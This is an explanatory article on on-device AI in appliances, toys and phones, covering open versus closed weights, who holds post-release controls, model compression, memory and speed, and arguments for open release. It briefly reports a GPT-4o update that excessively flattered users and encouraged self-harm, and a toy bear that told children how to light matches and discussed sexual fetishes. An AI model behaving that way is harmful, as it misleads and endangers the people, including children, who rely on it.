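# On-device AI and the effect of open release on control

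## Where an AI model runs and who can still change it

On-device AI runs inside the product a person is using, such as a phone, refrigerator, toy or car. Most people know AI as a chatbot that runs in a company's data center and reaches them over the internet. Smaller models now fit into household hardware, and product makers have begun to build them in. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so a toymaker or appliance company can use one without asking the developer.

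People disagree about how far developers should go in publishing their models. Supporters expect publication to bring AI into products sooner and to keep a few companies from running all of it. Opponents reply that a developer who publishes a model can no longer monitor, repair or withdraw it, and that the most capable models may need that kind of control. Both sides rely on claims about who can access a model once it is in use. Those claims depend on where the model runs and who has a copy of it, which are easily confused.

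### Weights and inference

A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. During training, the model's developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. After training, the weights normally stay fixed until someone alters or replaces them.

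Inference is the use of a finished model, in which a computer combines an input with the weights to calculate an output. With a language model, the computer first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Anyone with the weights, a program to run them and enough memory can do this on a machine with no internet connection, without the developer's involvement or knowledge.

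Memory often limits which models a device can run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released for download, takes up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Running it requires at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $25,000 each. An eight-billion-weight version of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, runs on a personal computer. A household product therefore runs a small model or a heavily compressed large one, or sends the work to another computer.

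There are two ways to change how a model behaves, and a person who can use one cannot always use the other. The first is to change the weights, either by fine-tuning (further training on new data) or by replacing the weights file. The second is to change the software around the model, such as the standing instructions that accompany every request or the filters that check inputs and outputs.

### What a developer publishes

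A closed model is one whose developer does not publish the weights. Outsiders may still have considerable access to it. Bengio and colleagues list several levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, to chatbot apps, to programming interfaces (APIs) that let other companies' software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, which gives the customer a model that behaves differently while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

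*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text, and that may include pre-processing, one or several models, and post-processing. Scientists therefore cannot tell which part produced a result, and the company that runs the procedure can intervene at several points.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. News reports often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for releases that include the training data, training code and documentation along with the weights, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch. Its examples include OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. DeepSeek-R1 and the models of the French company Mistral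 count only as open-weight because their developers withheld the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has set a standard for AI that falls between these two categories. It requires detailed information about the training data but not necessarily all of it.

Meta's Llama models come under a license that sets conditions on their use. Because of those conditions and the missing training code, Bengio and colleagues do not count the models as open source. A developer can go to court to enforce a license, but the license gives it no technical means of stopping a computer that already has the file from running the model.

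The weights matter most for control after release. Training data help a researcher understand why a model behaves as it does, but nobody needs them to run or fine-tune the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly treats publication of the weights alone as enough for an "open release". It also notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision.

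### Three arrangements in one word

"AI appliance" can mean any product that uses an AI model for some of its functions. The model may be hosted, meaning it runs on a company's servers and the product reaches it over a network, or on-device, meaning it runs inside the product. Either kind of model can have open or closed weights.

A model with open weights can still run on a server instead of the user's device. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a research system in which young children design and test talking toys. The toy's replies come from Llama 3.2 3B, an open-weight model from Meta, but the model runs on a server that the researchers manage, and the children talk to it through a web browser. By contrast, in June 2026 Apple announced AFM 3 Core, a model with three billion weights that runs on Apple devices. The model is closed, since the announcement offers no download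 of the weights.

For the question of control, it helps to sort appliances into three arrangements.

A product that calls a hosted model needs little more than a microphone or camera and a network connection. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, worked this way in 2025. By default it used GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, and customers could pick a different model through a web portal. Mattel's Hello Barbie, an earlier talking doll, relied on narrow, task-specific AI, as *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) explains, while toys like Kumma use language models similar to those in chatbots for adults. They can talk about anything and, like those chatbots, tend to make things up.

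A device may run a model with closed weights, as Apple's devices do with AFM 3 Core. The device's owner physically possesses the storage that holds the weights, so their secrecy depends on the device's protections. A hosted model's weights are out of the user's reach because they are stored elsewhere.

A product may also run open weights. The product maker downloads a model, perhaps fine-tunes it, and installs it. The maker needs no account with the developer, who may not know that the product exists. ToyTalk's model has about as many weights as AFM 3 Core, so a toy with a powerful enough processor could in principle run it on the toy itself. People can also run open weights without a product maker, as they do when they run the small version of R1 on their own computers.

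Many products mix these arrangements. Apple's June 2026 family has two models for the device and three for servers, the largest of which handles the most demanding requests. Samsung has moved food recognition in its refrigerators from the device toward the cloud. Samsung (2025) said that the camera system in its Family Hub refrigerators recognized up to 37 kinds of fresh food on-device, and it announced a successor built with Google's Gemini model and cloud service. SoyaCincau's *Samsung's Smart Fridge Now Reads Food Labels With Cloud AI* (2026) describes the newer system as cloud AI. In September 2026, Samsung began sending the Gemini version to more countries as an over-the-air update, including to refrigerators released as far back as 2021 (Samsung, 2026). The update made refrigerators sold with a small on-device recognizer depend in part on another company's model.

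### Five levers

Post-release control is the ability to monitor, restrict, repair or withdraw a model after others have started using it. It relies on five mechanisms.

A company that runs a model behind an API can require customers to identify themselves and can monitor their requests for patterns of misuse. It can't see how people use a copy on someone else's machine unless the software around the model sends reports back.

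Filtering blocks harmful inputs before they reach the model and harmful outputs before they reach the user. The filters are usually separate programs. A developer can publish them alongside open weights, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Repair means correcting the model itself or replacing it with a better version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything. A developer of open weights can also publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot make sure that anyone adopts it.

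Revoking access cuts off a particular customer or user, while withdrawal ends use of the model for everybody. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, and websites that host it could deter casual users by taking it down, but existing copies would still work.

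The table shows who holds each means of control in the ordinary case, where the developer and the product maker are different companies and the product goes online from time to time. The entries for closed weights are inferences from who has the model file and who runs the update channel. A later section covers how well these controls work in practice.

| Lever | Product calls a hosted model | Product runs closed weights | Product runs open weights |
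|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Developer and product maker | Product maker, if the product reports back | Product maker, if the product reports back |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Developer and product maker | Product maker | Product maker; an owner with access to the software can remove the filter |
| Repair the model | Developer | Developer supplies the fix, product maker sends it | Product maker; an owner with access to the software |
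| Revoke access | Developer and product maker | Product maker | Product maker in its own products; nobody elsewhere |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Product maker, by update | Product maker in its own products; nobody elsewhere |

The developer does not appear in the last column because it holds none of the five levers, though it can still advise, publish a new version or go to court over a license. The product maker may hold all five for the products it has sold, if it built in a way to update them. So nobody can recall the published file of an open-weight model, but a refrigerator maker may be able to recall the copies running in its refrigerators.

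The hosted column applies when the developer runs the server. If the product maker runs an open-weight model on its own server, as ToyTalk's researchers do, the product maker has the controls that the developer would otherwise have, but it can withdraw the model only from that server.

### When the developer and the product maker are different companies

The case of Kumma, a toy bear made by FoloToy, shows how control is divided between the company that provides a model and the company that builds a product on it. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had told its testers how to find and light matches and had discussed sexual fetishes in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) recounts. The suspension revoked FoloToy's access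 without a recall of the bears, but it did not stop them from talking. FoloToy said that it was pausing sales, yet when AFP checked the company's website that week, the bear was still for sale at $99 and, according to the site, now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

Before the end of the month, FoloToy announced that it was selling the toys again after what it called a full week of review. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 offered in the customer portal. Neither company confirmed that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. FoloToy later wrote that the consumer group had found the toy "better behaved" in a follow-up test.

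OpenAI could decide whether its model answered children through FoloToy's bears, but it could not choose the model that replaced it or take the toy off the market. FoloToy could change the bears' model and add safety rules from its own servers, but it could not retrain GPT-4o. Families could choose from the options FoloToy gave them or turn the bear off.

Samsung and Google divide the work in a similar way. Google provides Gemini and can change it without sending anything to a refrigerator. Samsung decides whether the refrigerator uses Gemini and controls the refrigerator's software updates. It has promised to provide updates for Wi-Fi appliances launched in 2024 or later for up to seven years after launch. If Google withdrew the model, Samsung would have to find a substitute or do without the function.

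Apple built its models in collaboration with Google, and the most capable of them runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud. Apple has chosen to give up part of one of the controls listed in the table, though it might be expected to keep them all because the models are custom-made for its own devices and services. It says that the servers for its larger models never store users' data or share it with anyone, "including Apple". If the system works as Apple describes, the company can repair or withdraw a hosted model but cannot look back through what people asked it.

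## How a capable model is fitted into a household product

To run a model inside a product, a company has to fit it to the product's memory, chip and power supply. Most companies adapt a finished model, because training a new one costs far more. They shrink the model, train it further for the job, convert it for the chip and connect it to the product's sensors and controls. Some companies skip a step or change the order.

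### Choosing and training a small model

The base model largely determines what the product can do. A company compares the candidates' capabilities, size and license terms. If the weights are open, the company can download several models and test them on its own hardware before telling anyone what it is building.

Bonsai 27B shows how several organizations can build on one model without dealing with each other. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published Qwen3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone alter and sell the model if they keep the required notices. In July 2026 PrismML, a start-up founded by Caltech researchers, compressed the model enough to fit on a phone and published the result as Bonsai 27B (*Announcing Bonsai 27B*, 2026). A month later hipfire, a project for running language models on AMD graphics chips, converted PrismML's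 files for its own software. Bonsai is a derivative model (one made by altering another model), and hipfire's version is a derivative of Bonsai.

When no small model does the job well enough, a developer can train one (the student) on the outputs of a larger model (the teacher), a method called distillation. The developer runs the same text through both and adjusts the student until its probabilities for each next token are close to the teacher's. These probabilities contain more information than the correct next token alone. After "the soup is too", a teacher might give "hot" 50 percent and "salty" 20 percent, so the student learns that both are reasonable and that "Tuesday" is not.

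A common measure of the gap between the teacher and the student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives a token probability p and the student gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match. A developer with the teacher's weights can calculate this divergence. If the teacher is a hosted model that returns only text, the student has to learn from that text.

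Fine-tuning prepares the model for one task, using examples of inputs paired with the outputs the product maker wants. A small model that is mediocre at general conversation can do well at a narrow task. According to Szabat's *Edge AI in Production* (2026), the writing assistant Grammarly fine-tuned an existing model to correct grammar on the user's own computer and has begun shipping it to some users. Its engineers also raised the model's speed from 50 to about 210 tokens per second.

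Makers often avoid changing all of a model's weights. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. For a layer whose weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. The maker therefore trains less than one percent as many numbers. One copy of the base model can also serve several tasks, each with its own add-on.

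### Quantization and memory

Whether a model fits in a device depends mostly on one calculation:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish a model's weights at 16 bits each. At that size, the 27 billion weights of Qwen3.6 27B take up 54 GB (27 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte). No phone has that much memory, and few laptops do.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. In a typical four-bit scheme, the software divides the weights into small groups, finds a scale for each group, and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels on that scale. It stores the levels and the scales and discards the original values. When the model runs, the software multiplies each level by its group's scale to approximate the original weight.

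PrismML reduced the number of bits per weight much further. In the ternary version of Bonsai, every weight is −1, 0 or +1, and each group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit scale. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and the shared scale adds 16 ÷ 128, or 0.125 bits. The total is 1.71 bits per weight, which brings the model down to 5.9 GB. The 1-bit version allows only −1 and +1, so it needs 1.125 bits per weight and 3.9 GB.

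The ternary version takes up more space than that in practice. Current software stores each three-way weight in two bits, so the language model needs about 7.2 GB, according to PrismML's model card, *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports 8.49 GB for the version in Apple's MLX format. Other compressed models can also use more bits than their labels suggest. By PrismML's count, a popular "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6 27B averages 2.8 bits per weight, and a "4-bit" version averages 5.2.

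A phone also reserves memory for other things. According to PrismML, a single app on a 12 GB iPhone can use about 6 GB, which is too little for the ternary version but leaves the 1-bit version some room for its key-value cache. The cache stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that the model does not have to recalculate them, and it grows as the conversation gets longer.

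The card for the phone version, which squ0sh reposted in *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit*, shows how memory use grows with the length of the text. In Apple's format, the model peaks at 5.9 GB with 4,000 tokens and 6.3 GB with 10,000, so a longish conversation would already exceed the iPhone's limit. Compressing the cache to four bits greatly reduces memory use, but 100,000 tokens still take about 6.8 GB. PrismML advertises a capacity of 262,000 tokens for both versions, but by these figures only a computer could use all of it.

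### What the compression cost

PrismML compared both versions with the original on 15 benchmarks. It let the models write out their reasoning before answering.

| | Original, 16 bits | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal size | 54 GB | 5.9 GB | 3.9 GB |
| Math | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
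| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The company summarizes this as 95 percent of the original's performance for the ternary version and 90 percent for the 1-bit version. Those averages overstate how well the phone version would work as a household assistant. Math held up best, while the largest losses came in vision, tool use and following instructions, which a model needs to read a camera image and operate an oven. In one tool-use test, the model looks things up and makes changes for a simulated customer. The original failed 17 percent of the test and the 1-bit version failed 39 percent. PrismML says in its announcement that tool calling stays "within a few points" of the original, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 14 points.

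Milder compression barely lowers scores on the same tests. The 17.6 GB "4-bit" version scored 84.99, against 85.07 for the original. A product with 24 GB to spare could use that version, so the heavy losses come from compressing the model enough to fit on a phone.

Product makers could miss such losses in casual testing, such as asking the model a few trivia questions. The conventional "2-bit" version still scored 88.9 on a broad test of factual knowledge, but only 57.5 on a set of competition math problems, where the original scored 93.3.

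Hipfire's outside measurements are less favorable to Bonsai. Hipfire measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of seven means that, on average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 7.4 for a four-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B, 16.7 for ternary Bonsai and 17.8 for the 1-bit version. Hipfire also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each version's probabilities were from those of the four-bit model. The 1-bit version was about as far off as hipfire's own two-bit compression of the same model, though it was less than half the size. Plain three-bit compression came much closer but needed 11 GB.

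Both sets of results can be right. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary prose, and a model can get worse at that while still reaching correct answers in math. Hipfire's sample was also small, at eight passages of 512 tokens. But people use a kitchen assistant more for conversation than for math, so a maker would want to test it on real household requests before relying on a 90 percent figure.

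### Memory bandwidth and speed

To produce each new token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. On phones and laptops this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it limits how fast the model can write:

highest possible tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. The chip in the iPhone 17 Pro has a bandwidth of up to 75.8 GB per second, according to Notebookcheck. Dividing that by the 1-bit version's 3.9 GB gives a ceiling of about 19 tokens per second. At 16 bits the ceiling would be 1.4 tokens per second, even if the phone had enough memory to hold the model.

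PrismML measured 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Part of the gap between this speed and the ceiling comes from Apple's format, which stores an extra number for each group of weights. This increases the model's size to 4.2 GB and lowers the ceiling to 18 tokens per second. The rest of the gap comes from calculations, the cache and other overhead. PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit* reports 44 tokens per second on the same phone for the company's smaller 1-bit model, which has eight billion weights. The formula gives a ceiling of about 67 for that model, so both models reach roughly 60 to 65 percent of the speed the memory allows.

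Eleven tokens per second is faster than most people speak, which is enough for a spoken reply. But PrismML's scores come from models that reason at length before answering. If a question took 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the phone would run for three minutes and use about 3 percent of its battery before it began to answer. The phone is also slow to read long inputs. At 111 tokens per second, a 10,000-token document would take a minute and a half.

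The formula gives an upper limit on speed, and a device can run well below it. On hipfire's test machine, switching from the ternary to the 1-bit version almost halved the bytes read per token but raised the speed only from 22.4 to 28.2 tokens per second. On an Nvidia H100, a data center processor with very fast memory, the two versions ran at nearly the same speed because other delays took up most of the time.

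Speculative decoding produces more tokens each time the weights are read. A small "drafter" model predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that agree with its own probabilities. PrismML trained a drafter for Bonsai partly by distillation from Bonsai. The drafter raised the ternary version's speed on an H100 from 98 to about 132 tokens per second. PrismML leaves it off by default on Apple devices because checking the predictions there does not yet save enough time.

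### Mixture-of-experts models

Bonsai is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides much of each layer into smaller blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts, and the model skips the rest. Different tokens use different experts, so the device still has to keep all of them somewhere.

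With this design, the memory calculation still counts every weight, but the speed calculation counts only those the model uses for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Alibaba model, has 35 billion weights and uses about three billion per token. At four bits per weight, it reads roughly 1.5 GB per token, so the iPhone 17 Pro's bandwidth would allow up to 50 tokens per second. A dense model with 27 billion weights, also at four bits, would generate fewer than six.

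The phone doesn't have enough memory for all the model's experts. Each of the 40 layers has 256 experts, which take about 310 MB per layer at four bits, or more than 12 GB altogether, as PyTorchKR's *edge0* (2026) explains. The software it describes, from a company called Edge0, leaves the experts in the device's storage and loads only those it needs. Storage is much slower than memory, so the software tries to predict which experts the model will use and fetches them ahead of time. Edge0 (2026) reports more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, with about 2.5 GB of memory in use.

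In November 2026 Edge0 applied the same idea to a much larger model. Edge0-145B has 145 billion weights and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. At four bits each, the weights would take 72.5 GB. Edge0 reports a peak of 29 GB on a laptop and more than 80 tokens per second. It keeps frequently used experts in the graphics processor's memory, about 40 GB of experts in the laptop's main memory, and another 48 GB of vocabulary data in storage. To save more space, each group of 64 experts shares two large grids of weights, and each expert stores only what makes it different.

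At four bits each, 10 billion active weights come to 5 GB per token. Generating 80 tokens per second would take 400 GB per second of bandwidth, about five times what the iPhone has, though speculative decoding lowers this requirement. A dense model of the same total size would need 5,800 GB per second. PrismML fitted a large model onto small hardware by storing every weight at very low precision, while Edge0 did so by keeping most of the weights out of the fastest memory at any given moment.

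The 29 GB peak presumably counts only part of the machine's memory, since the experts in main memory alone take up 40 GB. KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026) notes that the company did not specify which laptop it tested, though it gave one with 48 GB as an example. Edge0 also ran most of the benchmark comparisons itself. The hardware such models run on is far more powerful than a refrigerator's, and Edge0 puts the laptop's typical power draw at about 120 watts.

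A device can run far larger models from storage if the user is willing to wait. In July, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* that a demonstration called Colibrì ran a 1.5 TB model with 25 GB of memory, but slowly.

### From the model file to the finished product

A compressed model still has to work with the product's chip. Researchers usually write models in PyTorch, a software library designed for full computers. A conversion program records the model's calculations as a sequence of basic operations, replaces them with operations that the chip supports, and plans where in memory to store each result. It can assign suitable parts to a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit specialized for this kind of arithmetic, and leave the rest to the main processor. ExecuTorch, an extension of PyTorch for small devices, supports both types of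 processor, as PyTorch's *Efficient Edge AI on Arm CPUs and NPUs* (2026) explains.

Conversion can damage a model in ways that are hard to spot. PrismML's converter and hipfire's loading software both add one to the same weights, which would have made those weights about twice as large as they should be without a correction. Compression settings need care too. Google's *Accelerating on-device AI*, about running an audio generator on phones, says that quantizing all the weights naively causes "a severe loss in audio quality", so engineers often keep a few sensitive parts at higher precision.

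The product maker then connects the model to sensors and controls. A vision model turns a camera image into a series of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. Bonsai's vision component takes up 0.63 GB and loads only when an image arrives. The language model produces text, which ordinary software has to turn into a command. The product maker can require the text to follow a fixed format and reject anything else.

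Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* describes a setup in which Home Assistant, free software for controlling a home, sends a model a picture of a chicken coop every five minutes and asks how many birds are inside. The software accepts only a number, which it can then use like a reading from any other sensor. Spoken commands go first to a conventional program with a fixed list of phrases. That program handles "Turn on the kitchen light" itself, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" goes on to the language model. The conventional program responds faster and does the same thing every time, which is a good reason to leave anything safety-critical to it.

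Finally, the maker installs the model at the factory or provides it as a download. The file can be several gigabytes, so a product that may later need a better model must have spare storage for it. A later section covers the problems of sending that model to products already in people's homes.

### What is on sale in 2026

Phones have the most capable on-device models that ordinary buyers use. The Decoder reports that the stronger of Apple's two on-device models needs an iPhone with at least 12 GB of memory. Szabat writes that Siri's speech recognition and speech output run on the phone, as does the translation people hear through AirPods. Apple has been testing Bonsai's compression, though PrismML's chief executive called the talks "very early".

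Google builds a closed model called Gemini Nano into Android phones and the Chrome browser. It checks phone calls for signs of fraud, and web developers can use it to translate or summarize text. Google's messaging app also has to check for scams on the phone, because its messages are end-to-end encrypted and Google's servers cannot read them. Many other on-device models are tiny and have nothing to do with conversation. Snapchat's camera effects often use models of about 10 MB, and WhatsApp uses a tiny model to estimate network quality during video calls.

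With large appliances it is often hard to tell where the model runs. Samsung's *Home Companion* (2026) describes appliances with voice recognition, screens and cameras that "see, hear and understand" without saying which of these functions depend on a server. The Gemini food recognition in Samsung's refrigerators is a cloud service. The Portal, a small round touchscreen for home control from LG's Homey brand, relies on a separate Homey hub, the cloud or the owner's own server for computing, according to LeiTech (2026), a Chinese technology outlet that covered September's IFA trade show in Berlin. Midea and Hisense showed systems in which several AI agents coordinate appliances. LeiTech found that many such agents were still demonstrations, and that manufacturers had not yet explained which work is done in the home and which in the cloud.

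Home hubs are the clearest case of large models running locally in the home. UGREEN, which makes home storage devices, introduced its HomeAgent range at IFA. These boxes store a family's files and camera footage, control household devices and run AI models. They recognize people, pets and packages locally, and owners can search their videos by description. The most expensive one contains an Nvidia Jetson Thor, a computer designed for robots. Anker's MindBase also evaluates camera alerts locally, using a chip that can perform 26 trillion operations per second. SwitchBot's AI Hub can perform six trillion, compared with about 35 trillion for the NPU in an iPhone 17 Pro.

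Those numbers measure how fast a chip can calculate, which matters for analyzing video and reading long inputs. They are a poor guide to how fast it can generate text, which depends on memory bandwidth. A buyer who wants to know whether a hub can hold a conversation would learn more from its memory specifications.

Appliances at the other extreme understand a limited set of spoken commands with no internet connection. Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, describes offline voice assistants from a firm called Sensory. One for a microwave oven uses a language model that was shrunk from 17 MB to 1.6 MB. The 1-bit Bonsai is more than 2,000 times larger than that version. A 1.6 MB model can work out that someone wants two minutes on high power, but it is too limited to give advice. Chips in this class are improving, though, and in November 2026 Arm presented one that generates pictures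 of faces at 128 by 128 pixels.

Home Assistant lets its users connect it to a hosted model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, run an open-weight model on a computer at home, or do without a language model. In its contributors' tests, recent local models that used at least 8 GB of graphics memory performed "nearly" as well as hosted ones at household tasks. For one test of response times, the project ran a model with four billion weights on an RTX 3090, a powerful graphics card for gaming. The assistant took 5.3 seconds to start telling a long story when it waited for the complete text, and about half a second when it began speaking after the first few words.

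### Why appliances lag behind phones

Cost favors hosted models in cheap products. If a family asks its refrigerator 20 questions a day and each answer takes 200 tokens, generating the answers at the speed Bonsai reaches on an iPhone would take about six minutes a day. The chip and memory the owner paid for would sit idle the rest of the time, whereas a processor in a data center can serve other households. Server fees add up for cameras that have to be analyzed all day, or for agents that make hundreds of model calls per task, which makes local hardware more attractive. That may be why local hubs have started with security cameras.

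Heat is a tighter constraint. An iPhone running the 1-bit Bonsai slows from 11 to 10.8 tokens per second after a little more than five minutes. PrismML estimates that a full charge yields about 67,000 tokens. At that speed, the battery would last less than two hours of continuous writing, which implies a draw of roughly 11 watts. A phone can get rid of that much heat, but Edge0-145B draws 120 watts, which would require a fan or a large metal heat sink, and a toy or a thermostat has no room for either. LeiTech argues that home robots should leave heavy computing to a fixed box in the house, since they also have to carry their own batteries.

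Refrigerators last 10 to 15 years and air conditioners at least eight, while many people replace their phones every few years. Hardly any appliance lets its owner add memory or change the chip. LeiTech says that most AI appliances have too little spare computing power for later models and that some have sensors that newer software cannot use. A voluntary Chinese national standard that took effect in May 2026 grades appliances from L1 to L5, with generative AI starting at L4. LeiTech puts most of the "AI appliances" sold in recent years at L1 or L2.

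Old hardware can gain abilities when models shrink. The iPhone 17 Pro went on sale ten months before Bonsai existed, yet it can run a model that would have needed 54 GB at full precision. Its 12 GB of memory makes this possible. An appliance maker would have to pay for similar spare memory years in advance, without knowing which models might use it.

A household product can use a capable model without having a powerful chip if the model runs on a server. When Samsung brought Gemini to its American refrigerators in May 2026, it included only those from 2024 and 2025, and LeiTech concluded that people who had bought one in 2023 would never get it. But the September update reached some refrigerators from 2021, whose chips did not have to run Gemini.

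## The case for open release

Supporters of open release want product makers to have an alternative to AI services that other companies can shut down. The owner of a 2021 Samsung refrigerator, for example, may now be able to use Gemini, but only as long as Google and Samsung keep the service going. Supporters argue that companies will put AI into products sooner if they can download a capable model than if they have to rent one. They also think it is safer for many organizations to hold such models than for a few to control them all.

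Researchers at the chip designer Nvidia set out much of the economic argument in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies made the broader case in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026).

### How a free download could speed up products

Suppose a small company wants to sell a talking oven. If it uses a hosted model, it pays the developer each time someone speaks to the oven, for as long as the oven lasts, but the customer pays only once. The company has to raise the price, charge a subscription or rely on customers rarely using the feature. If it installs an open-weight model instead, its main costs are the chip and memory, which it knows before it sells the first oven.

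The company also does not need anyone's permission to start. It can build a prototype without signing a contract or describing its plans to a developer that might become a competitor. The license may set conditions, as Meta's does for Llama, but the company can read them in advance.

A manufacturer that has a model's weights can adapt the model to a device such as an oven. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API can't compress the result or convert it for another chip. The letter describes the advantage as matching "the right model to the right job at the right cost", with the largest models kept for the hardest problems.

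Once the model runs inside the oven, it works without an internet connection, and the family's conversations don't have to leave the kitchen. Closed on-device models, such as Apple's, offer the same benefits. Openness matters here because the oven company can't install Apple's model and would have to persuade another developer to hand over a closed one.

Finally, the supplier can't take an open model away. OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on controlled data sharing, points out in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that a hosted provider may change its access policy for commercial reasons or retire a model. Governments can also interrupt the service. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. An appliance that depended on one of them would have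 needed a substitute at once, while one with open weights on the device would have kept working, as it would if the model's developer went bankrupt.

Neither the letter nor the Nvidia paper names a household product that has outlived its supplier in this way, so this part of the argument relies on how files work rather than on past examples. Open release also protects only the version the company already has. In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

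That report finds that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because the models are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". This explanation is more convincing because the report is hostile to Chinese AI. But the companies questioned for it, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, sell services and software. The letter likewise mentions factories, hospitals and farms but not household appliances. A later section looks at whether the same reasons have brought AI into products sooner.

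### Nvidia's argument for small models

The Nvidia paper is about agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. Most of those calls are narrow and repetitive, such as pulling a date out of a message or writing a command in a fixed format. The paper argues that small models can handle most of them, and that an agent should call a large model only for general reasoning or open conversation. It defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

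"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that running a model with 70 to 175 billion weights takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and arithmetic as running one with seven billion. A customer's bill may not differ by as much. Size alone explains much of the ratio, since a dense model with a tenth of the weights does about a tenth of the arithmetic.

The advantage is smaller against a mixture-of-experts model. Edge0-145B uses about 10 billion weights per token, so a dense model with seven billion would save about 30 percent of the arithmetic. The dense model would still need only about a twentieth of the memory.

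The paper proposes that a company replace a large model with small ones by recording its agent's calls, removing personal information and sorting the calls into recurring tasks. The company then picks a small model for each task and fine-tunes it, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning takes only a few hours of processor time, so the company can add or correct a behavior overnight. An appliance maker that followed this method would have to record what some families say to its products, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep private data in the home.

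Critics of small models say that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better. The paper argues that a task broken into simple steps needs little general understanding, and that fine-tuning can make a small model reliable enough for each step. This argument works well for oven commands but less well for a talking toy, because nobody can divide a child's conversation into known steps in advance. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, also favors small models for most agent work but reserves large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgments.

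The Nvidia paper concedes more on cost. It accepts as valid the objection that a data center may save more by keeping its processors busier than a smaller model would save, and says that "the jury is still out".

A company following the recipe has to compare several small models, fine-tune the best ones and run them itself, which is much easier if it can download them. Open weights are not strictly required, though. Google's Gemini Nano, for example, is small and closed.

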